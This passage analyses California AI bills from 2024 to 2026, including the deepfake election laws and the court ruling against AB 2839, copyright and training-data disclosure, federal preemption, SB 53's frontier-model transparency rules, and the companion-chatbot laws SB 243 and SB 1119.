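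Newsom signed both bills on September 17, 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued the same day. He attached the committee's analyses of both bills to his complaint, according to CourtListener's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 that October and made his final ruling against it in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

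| Issue | Committee staff, July 2024 | Court, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State's interest in fair elections | Compelling | Compelling |
| Deliberate or reckless lies | Outside constitutional protection | Intent to deceive is not enough to remove protection |
| Content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects | No objection | Too vague, and too speculative to count as real harm |
| Ban on harmful fakes but not flattering ones | No objection | Discrimination by viewpoint |
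| Right of any recipient to sue | No objection | Invites malicious lawsuits that could deter lawful speech |
| Satire and parody | Exempt | Exempt only with a label, which unlawfully compels speech |

Staff had identified the right test and the right state interest but relied too heavily on malice. They took that requirement from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision that limits defamation suits by public officials. Defamation law also requires the plaintiff to have suffered harm. AB 2839 adopted the malice requirement but let people sue without having been harmed. Mendez considered this broad right to sue the law's most significant departure from the traditional exceptions to free speech.

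Another possible explanation for the difference over satire is that legislators added the label requirement after the hearing, since staff listed satire and parody as exempt without mentioning a label. The requirement badly weakened the law's defense in court. Mendez found that the required text would often fill the whole screen and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

He also listed less restrictive options, such as banning false statements about when and where to vote, letting only harmed candidates sue, or paying for public education. The state's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct them. Mendez was not persuaded because the challengers had evidence that fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes already worked at scale. That dispute is partly factual, so stronger evidence might help a future law on this point.

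Pellerin had tried to repair the law before the final ruling. Her AB 502, which the committee heard in July 2025, moved the right to sue from recipients of the fakes to the people depicted in them. It also exempted unlabeled satire that a reasonable person would recognize as satire. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) called it unclear whether the satire change was enough. EFF and the First Amendment Coalition replied that the Constitution protects parody "regardless of whether a person gets the joke". Six weeks later, Mendez also objected to the law's focus on harmful portrayals and its "reasonably likely" standard, neither of which AB 502 changed.

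His order protects only Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, another creator of political humor, from state enforcement of AB 2839. Other speakers could still cite his reasoning if the state or a private plaintiff sued them. Legislators have since been more careful about Section 230. SB 1142, a later deepfake bill, has an express exception for liability that Section 230 prohibits, according to the Reason Foundation's *California can protect against defamatory deepfakes without chilling speech*. The foundation, which opposes making platforms liable for users' posts, argued that the exception conflicted with the bill's heavy penalties for slow removal.

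### AB 412 and the Copyright Act

Section 230 protects online services from claims over users' posts. The Copyright Act, which limits state laws on the control of creative works, became the main legal problem for Bauer-Kahan's AB 412. The bill would have required AI developers to publish certain information about their training data and to tell copyright owners, on request, which of their works they had used. Hollywood unions supported it. Technology companies said it would be nearly impossible to comply with and could expose trade secrets. The bill stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 but could still be considered in 2026.

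On December 8, 2025, Umberg and Bauer-Kahan held a joint informational hearing, with no vote, on AI and copyright at Stanford University. Umberg opened by saying that a single federal standard would be better, then added, "That's not going to happen", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). People had urged him to hold back because California's rules might become the national standard, which he said was "like catnip for me".

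Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, testified that AB 412 would probably not survive. Half a dozen colleagues she had consulted expected a court to strike it down because it conflicted with federal copyright law. She also thought federal judges were handling the subject fairly well. She counted 65 lawsuits against generative AI companies, nearly all of them over copying for training. Two of the three decisions by then had favored developers under fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. She expected the law to take five to ten years to settle.

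Samuelson thought California could require some disclosure and suggested the European Union's transparency rules as a model, though she warned that companies would claim their training data as a trade secret. She also saw plenty of room for state laws on deepfakes, privacy and safety.

Bauer-Kahan disagreed about AB 412. She told Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura (2025), in *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over*, that companies would sue over any bill she wrote and that she stood on "strong grounds, as it relates to states' rights". Her response does not answer Samuelson's objection that the bill conflicts with a federal law. A better defense would be that AB 412 only required disclosure and left federal courts to decide whether anyone had infringed a copyright. But the bill gave copyright owners a special right to demand information, which weakens that defense by tying the bill closely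 to the federal scheme. Umberg told the same reporters that the issue was too important to leave without some solution.

AB 2013, a 2024 law by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, was more cautious. It requires developers to publish information about their training data but gives copyright owners no special right to ask about their own works. Irwin said at the hearing that the bill had originally dealt with copyright, which she called "so incredibly complex". Dropping copyright from the bill reduced the risk of preemption but made the law less useful to an artist who wants to know whether a company copied a particular song or drawing.

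Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who studies the transparency of AI companies, doubted that the state could easily enforce AB 2013, since outsiders cannot reconstruct the training data to check what a company publishes. Although the law avoided copyright, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late December 2025, days before it took effect, arguing that the required disclosures would take its trade secrets and compel it to speak.

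### A federal law against state AI rules

Congress could also pass a general law that blocks state regulation of AI. It could displace far more of the committee's work than Section 230 or the Copyright Act, including rules on chatbots and frontier models that are unrelated to users' posts or creative works. When California was considering SB 1047, industry groups asked it to wait for federal rules. By 2025, some politicians in Washington wanted to block state laws without first agreeing on federal rules to replace them.

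House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their 2025 budget bill. Padilla told Axios that he could not think of anything "more irresponsible or stupid" (*California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban*). A group of 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all 50 states wrote to Congress opposing the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to attach a preemption measure to the annual defense bill and failed again, as Katzenberger and colleagues reported that December.

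On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order does not cancel state laws by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. At the end of 2025, Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a national AI standard.

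Irwin, who had been in Washington two weeks before the Stanford hearing to lobby against preemption, predicted that if Congress blocked state rules, it would not replace them with federal ones. Umberg's remarks about a federal standard reflected much the same view of Congress.

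## What became law, what was vetoed or held, and how far the committee shaped it

Unanimous votes in the Judiciary Committee did not reliably predict whether a bill would become law. In 2025 the committee passed SB 11, SB 53, SB 243 and SB 813 with no votes against, but only two of the four became law that year.

| Bill | Subject | In the legislature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety duties for the most powerful models | Committee added a definition of AI; Senate 32–1 | Veto, 2024 |
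| SB 53 | Frontier model transparency and whistleblowers | Committee 13–0; Assembly added most of the duties | Law, 2025 |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Committee 12–0; Assembly narrowed the duties | Law, 2025 |
| AB 316 | No defense that the AI acted autonomously | Committee staff defended its wording against industry objections | Law, 2025 |
| SB 11 | AI copies of a person's voice or likeness | Committee 12–0; Senate 38–0; Assembly 71–0 | Veto, 2025 |
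| AB 1064 | Chatbots capable of harming children | Passed both houses | Veto, 2025 |
| SB 813 | Private certification of AI | Committee 10–0, after replacing immunity with a presumption | No law in 2025; rewritten version in 2026 |
| AB 412 | Copyright and training data | Stalled in the committee | No law in 2025 |
| AB 1018 | Automated decisions about people | Did not reach the governor in 2025 | No law in 2025 |

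Newsom had signed SB 53 and SB 243 by October 13, 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). Varona (2025) reported in *Calif. Passes New Laws On Children's Use Of Social Media, AI* that he also signed a bill limiting the liability defenses of AI developers and users, a description that matches AB 316.

SB 813 is the clearest case of the committee changing a bill's course. It went on to the Appropriations Committee in 2025 but advanced no further that year. The version that returned in January 2026 had neither the immunity nor the presumption.

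### SB 243 after the committee's vote

The Judiciary Committee passed SB 243 on April 8, 2025, and the Assembly then rewrote much of it. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the Assembly's amendments significantly narrowed the bill's requirements, exempted certain products and removed the outside audits. The duty to avoid encouraging heavier use, which EFF had attacked as a restriction on speech, was also removed.

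The April version required three-hour reminders for all users, but the law requires them only for users the operator knows are minors. Other users get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. The law excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone smart speakers.

These changes met only some of the objections. The suicide protocol kept the phrase "including, but not limited to", which EFF had called too vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) added that the law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts but does not define them. To comply, operators may have to analyze and keep sensitive conversations. The forum also noted that whether an operator "knows" a user's age may depend on what information it collects, so a company that asked few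 questions might avoid the extra duties toward minors.

The right to sue remained unchanged, even though Senate Appropriations staff had warned that new claims could cost the trial courts hundreds of thousands of dollars, with an eight-hour court day costing about $10,500. But the narrower duties reduced what people could sue over. An adult harmed after receiving no reminders could have sued under the April version, but under the final law would have a claim only if the chatbot could have passed for a human or the operator had breached another duty.

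The compromise had only three listed supporters in September. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had backed the earlier version, was not among them, and CalChamber, TechNet and EFF remained opposed.

Little of the final text came from the Judiciary Committee. Its staff had suggested ways to make auditors more independent, but the Assembly removed the audits. The final text kept the right to sue, which the staff had described but not defended.

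### What the Assembly added to SB 53

Most of SB 53's duties were not in the bill when the Judiciary Committee passed it. The committee had reviewed protections for whistleblowers, but the Assembly's amendments of September 5, 2025 turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the main additions:

- Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and must follow it.
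- Developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model.
- Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act keeps SB 1047's computing threshold, but its fuller duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The casualty threshold for the risks it covers changed from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 deaths.

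The new duties drew on the work of a group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. In its final report, in June 2025, the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection. The Judiciary Committee had already approved the whistleblower provisions by then, but the rest of the act came much more from the governor's experts than from the committee.

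SB 53 also addresses only half of the committee staff's criticism of SB 1047, which was that the bill's standards were too vague and that it left too much checking to companies. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own framework and faces penalties for departing from it. The Attorney General therefore has a definite text to enforce, but a cautious company could make only modest promises, and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to check whether it keeps them.

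### The three vetoes

According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 he acknowledged that the problem was urgent but insisted that any rules be based on empirical evidence and able to adapt as the technology changed. SB 1047 would have restricted the training and release of dangerous models. SB 53, which he signed, instead requires companies to disclose how they handle risks, but does not set technical safety standards.

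AB 1064, by Bauer-Kahan, would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity. Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) reproduces his veto message. He called the conduct the bill targeted "abhorrent" but feared the restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that young people needed to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, and could not do so if the state kept them away from it. He promised to work with legislators on a narrower bill the following year, building on SB 243.

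His concern was reasonable. A chatbot composes its replies from statistical patterns, so an operator can make a harmful reply much less likely but can rarely prove that the system is incapable of one. A court might have read "foreseeably" to cover only known weaknesses, which would have allowed well-tested products. But operators would have had to risk launching before they knew how courts would read the word.

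SB 11, by Senator Angelique Ashby, would have made clear that existing law covers AI imitations through both the right of publicity, which lets people sue over the commercial use of their voice or likeness, and the criminal law on impersonation. It would also have required tools that can imitate people to carry a warning, and told the Judicial Council to review the use of AI-generated evidence in court.

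SB 11 was milder by the time it reached Newsom. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 11 (Ashby)* (2025) required warnings on tools designed to create any synthetic media, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 11* (2025), the final version covered only tools that could produce a realistic copy of a person, and the maximum penalty was $10,000 a day. The final version also replaced the bill's own definition of AI with the one that grew out of the committee's work on SB 1047. Chamber of Progress, the industry group that had mocked the fears behind SB 1047, supported the bill, but advertisers, CalChamber and TechNet did not.

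Before the veto, Christian Kurpiewski, the committee counsel who prepared the final analysis, noted that the Judicial Council was already writing a rule on generative AI in court work, which might satisfy the bill's provision on reviewing evidence. If it did, that provision would have been redundant, but this would not have been a reason to reject the provisions on publicity and impersonation.

### Private lawsuits and other explanations for the vetoes

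Bills with a private right of action did not consistently fare worse than bills without one. Newsom signed SB 243, which includes one, and SB 53, which lets employees sue over retaliation. In 2024 he signed AB 2839, which let any recipient of an election deepfake sue, but vetoed SB 1047, which left enforcement of its new duties to the Attorney General. The main counterexample is SB 11, which would have widened an existing right to sue.

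This group of bills is small and includes only those that reached the governor. Legislators who expect a veto can weaken or remove a right to sue beforehand, so the question of private lawsuits may affect a bill's wording more than whether the governor signs it.

The committee's other concerns were also poor predictors of a veto. Newsom signed AB 2655 even though staff had warned that it was vulnerable on free-speech grounds. He vetoed SB 1047, which staff had called vague, but signed SB 243 despite EFF's complaint that its suicide protocol was vague. His approval of AB 316 was consistent with staff's view that companies should answer for harm done with their tools, but one signature is weak evidence that he shared that view.

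Cost does not explain the pattern either. Newsom signed SB 53 even though the Department of Justice had expected to spend about $2 million a year on it, back when the plan was for the department to receive the incident reports. Much of SB 11's cost was uncertain because it depended on the number of new lawsuits and prosecutions, but the Judicial Council described its own costs as minor. Industry opposition is also a weak explanation, since CalChamber and TechNet opposed SB 53, SB 243 and SB 11.

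The breadth of the restrictions seems to explain two of the vetoes better. SB 1047 and AB 1064 could have kept a product off the market because of what it might do. SB 53 and SB 243, which became law, mostly let companies release their products if they publish plans, give notices and maintain protocols.

That distinction also appears in the governor's own policy. He set up a working group before he signed SB 53, and he asked for a narrower children's bill almost a year before he signed one. Because he described what he wanted in advance, his policy is more than a description of decisions he had already made. It is the best available explanation, although it does not account for SB 11.

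### Two Senate committees for AI

The Judiciary Committee lost part of its role in 2026. A new Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection, chaired by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, held its first hearing on April 6 and began reviewing AI bills. Some of these bills then also went to Judiciary. Judiciary staff wrote in their analysis of AB 2023, a children's chatbot bill, that the new committee would consider the overall policy while they focused on free speech and the confidentiality of audit reports.

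Expertise seems to have moved with the work from Judiciary to the privacy committee. The initials "CK" had appeared on Judiciary's main AI analyses since 2023 and were still on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) in January. By April they were on the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), while someone with the initials "AWM" wrote Judiciary's analysis of the same bill. Umberg, who was still chairing Judiciary in June, sat on both committees and voted for SB 1119 in each, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1119* (2026).

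The Judiciary Committee had a narrower role, but its legal review was still incomplete. Its staff concluded that AB 2023's notices were a minimal burden and that the bill's advertising limits appeared narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. They did not apply the First Amendment test to the bill's list of things a chatbot must not tell a child, such as that it is conscious, although these rules depend most directly on what the chatbot says.

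In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that text generated by an AI system acting on its own may not be protected human speech, but acknowledged that courts had only begun to consider the question.

### The children's chatbot bills of 2026

Padilla returned to the Judiciary Committee with SB 300 on January 13, 2026, three months after Newsom signed SB 243. The new bill would have required operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, while SB 243 required only "reasonable measures". Injured users could have enforced the stricter rule through SB 243's right to sue. Industry groups objected that legislators were replacing the standard before anyone had seen how it worked. In June the bill was pending in the Assembly's privacy committee, and another of Padilla's bills, SB 1119,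 soon moved ahead of it.

SB 1119 grew out of the veto of AB 1064. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to the measure's contents and to letting a company help write its own rules, and the two organizations halted the effort. Padilla's SB 1119 and Wicks's nearly identical AB 2023 then built on the measure's framework.

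The Judiciary Committee passed each bill 13 to 0. On August 30 the Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file at Padilla's request (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). The Assembly passed SB 1119 the next day (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026), so legislators no longer needed the matching Assembly bill.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported SB 1119. The law, called Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

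From July 2027, operators that let children use their chatbots must limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious. If a child appears to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Unlike AB 1064, the law does not require operators to prove that chatbots are incapable of harm before offering them to children, the kind of compromise Newsom had asked for.

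### How the new law is enforced

The right to sue under SB 1119 became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) gave children much stronger remedies than the final text, published by CalMatters (2026).

| | SB 243, 2025 | SB 1119 in Judiciary, April 2026 | SB 1119 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement | No civil penalties | Up to $5,000 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one, plus punitive damages | Same sums for each affected child; no express punitive damages |
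| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured by a violation | Any child who suffers actual harm | Children harmed by a breach of certain duties, including crisis protocols, time limits and content rules |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages; no express punitive damages |
| Minimum harm | Injury in fact | Actual harm | Financial loss above $1,000 or serious emotional distress, where the claim is for either of these |

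The Assembly made the most important changes in the last two weeks. On August 17 it added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, which would have come close to creating a special duty of care for chatbot companies. On August 28 it removed that duty and the punitive damages. Families can still bring an ordinary negligence claim under section 1714(a), because the law preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

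This bill became law, but cost may have shaped it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) predicted significant costs for the Attorney General to write audit regulations and major annual costs to publish a report. The final law requires neither the regulations nor the report.

SB 1119 restored the outside audits that the Assembly had removed from SB 243. Operators must have the first audit by 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The law has two sets of audit rules, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, also became law. If it did not, SB 1119 bars operators from making an auditor's pay depend on the results. That addresses Judiciary staff's concern about auditor independence in SB 243, though nothing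 in the record shows that the rule came from them.

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminders and the limits on sexual content. The bill had no urgency clause, so the repeal would normally take effect on January 1, 2027, but the new protections for children start on July 1. The text therefore appears to leave a six-month gap in which minors would have only the rules that cover all users, such as the suicide protocol.
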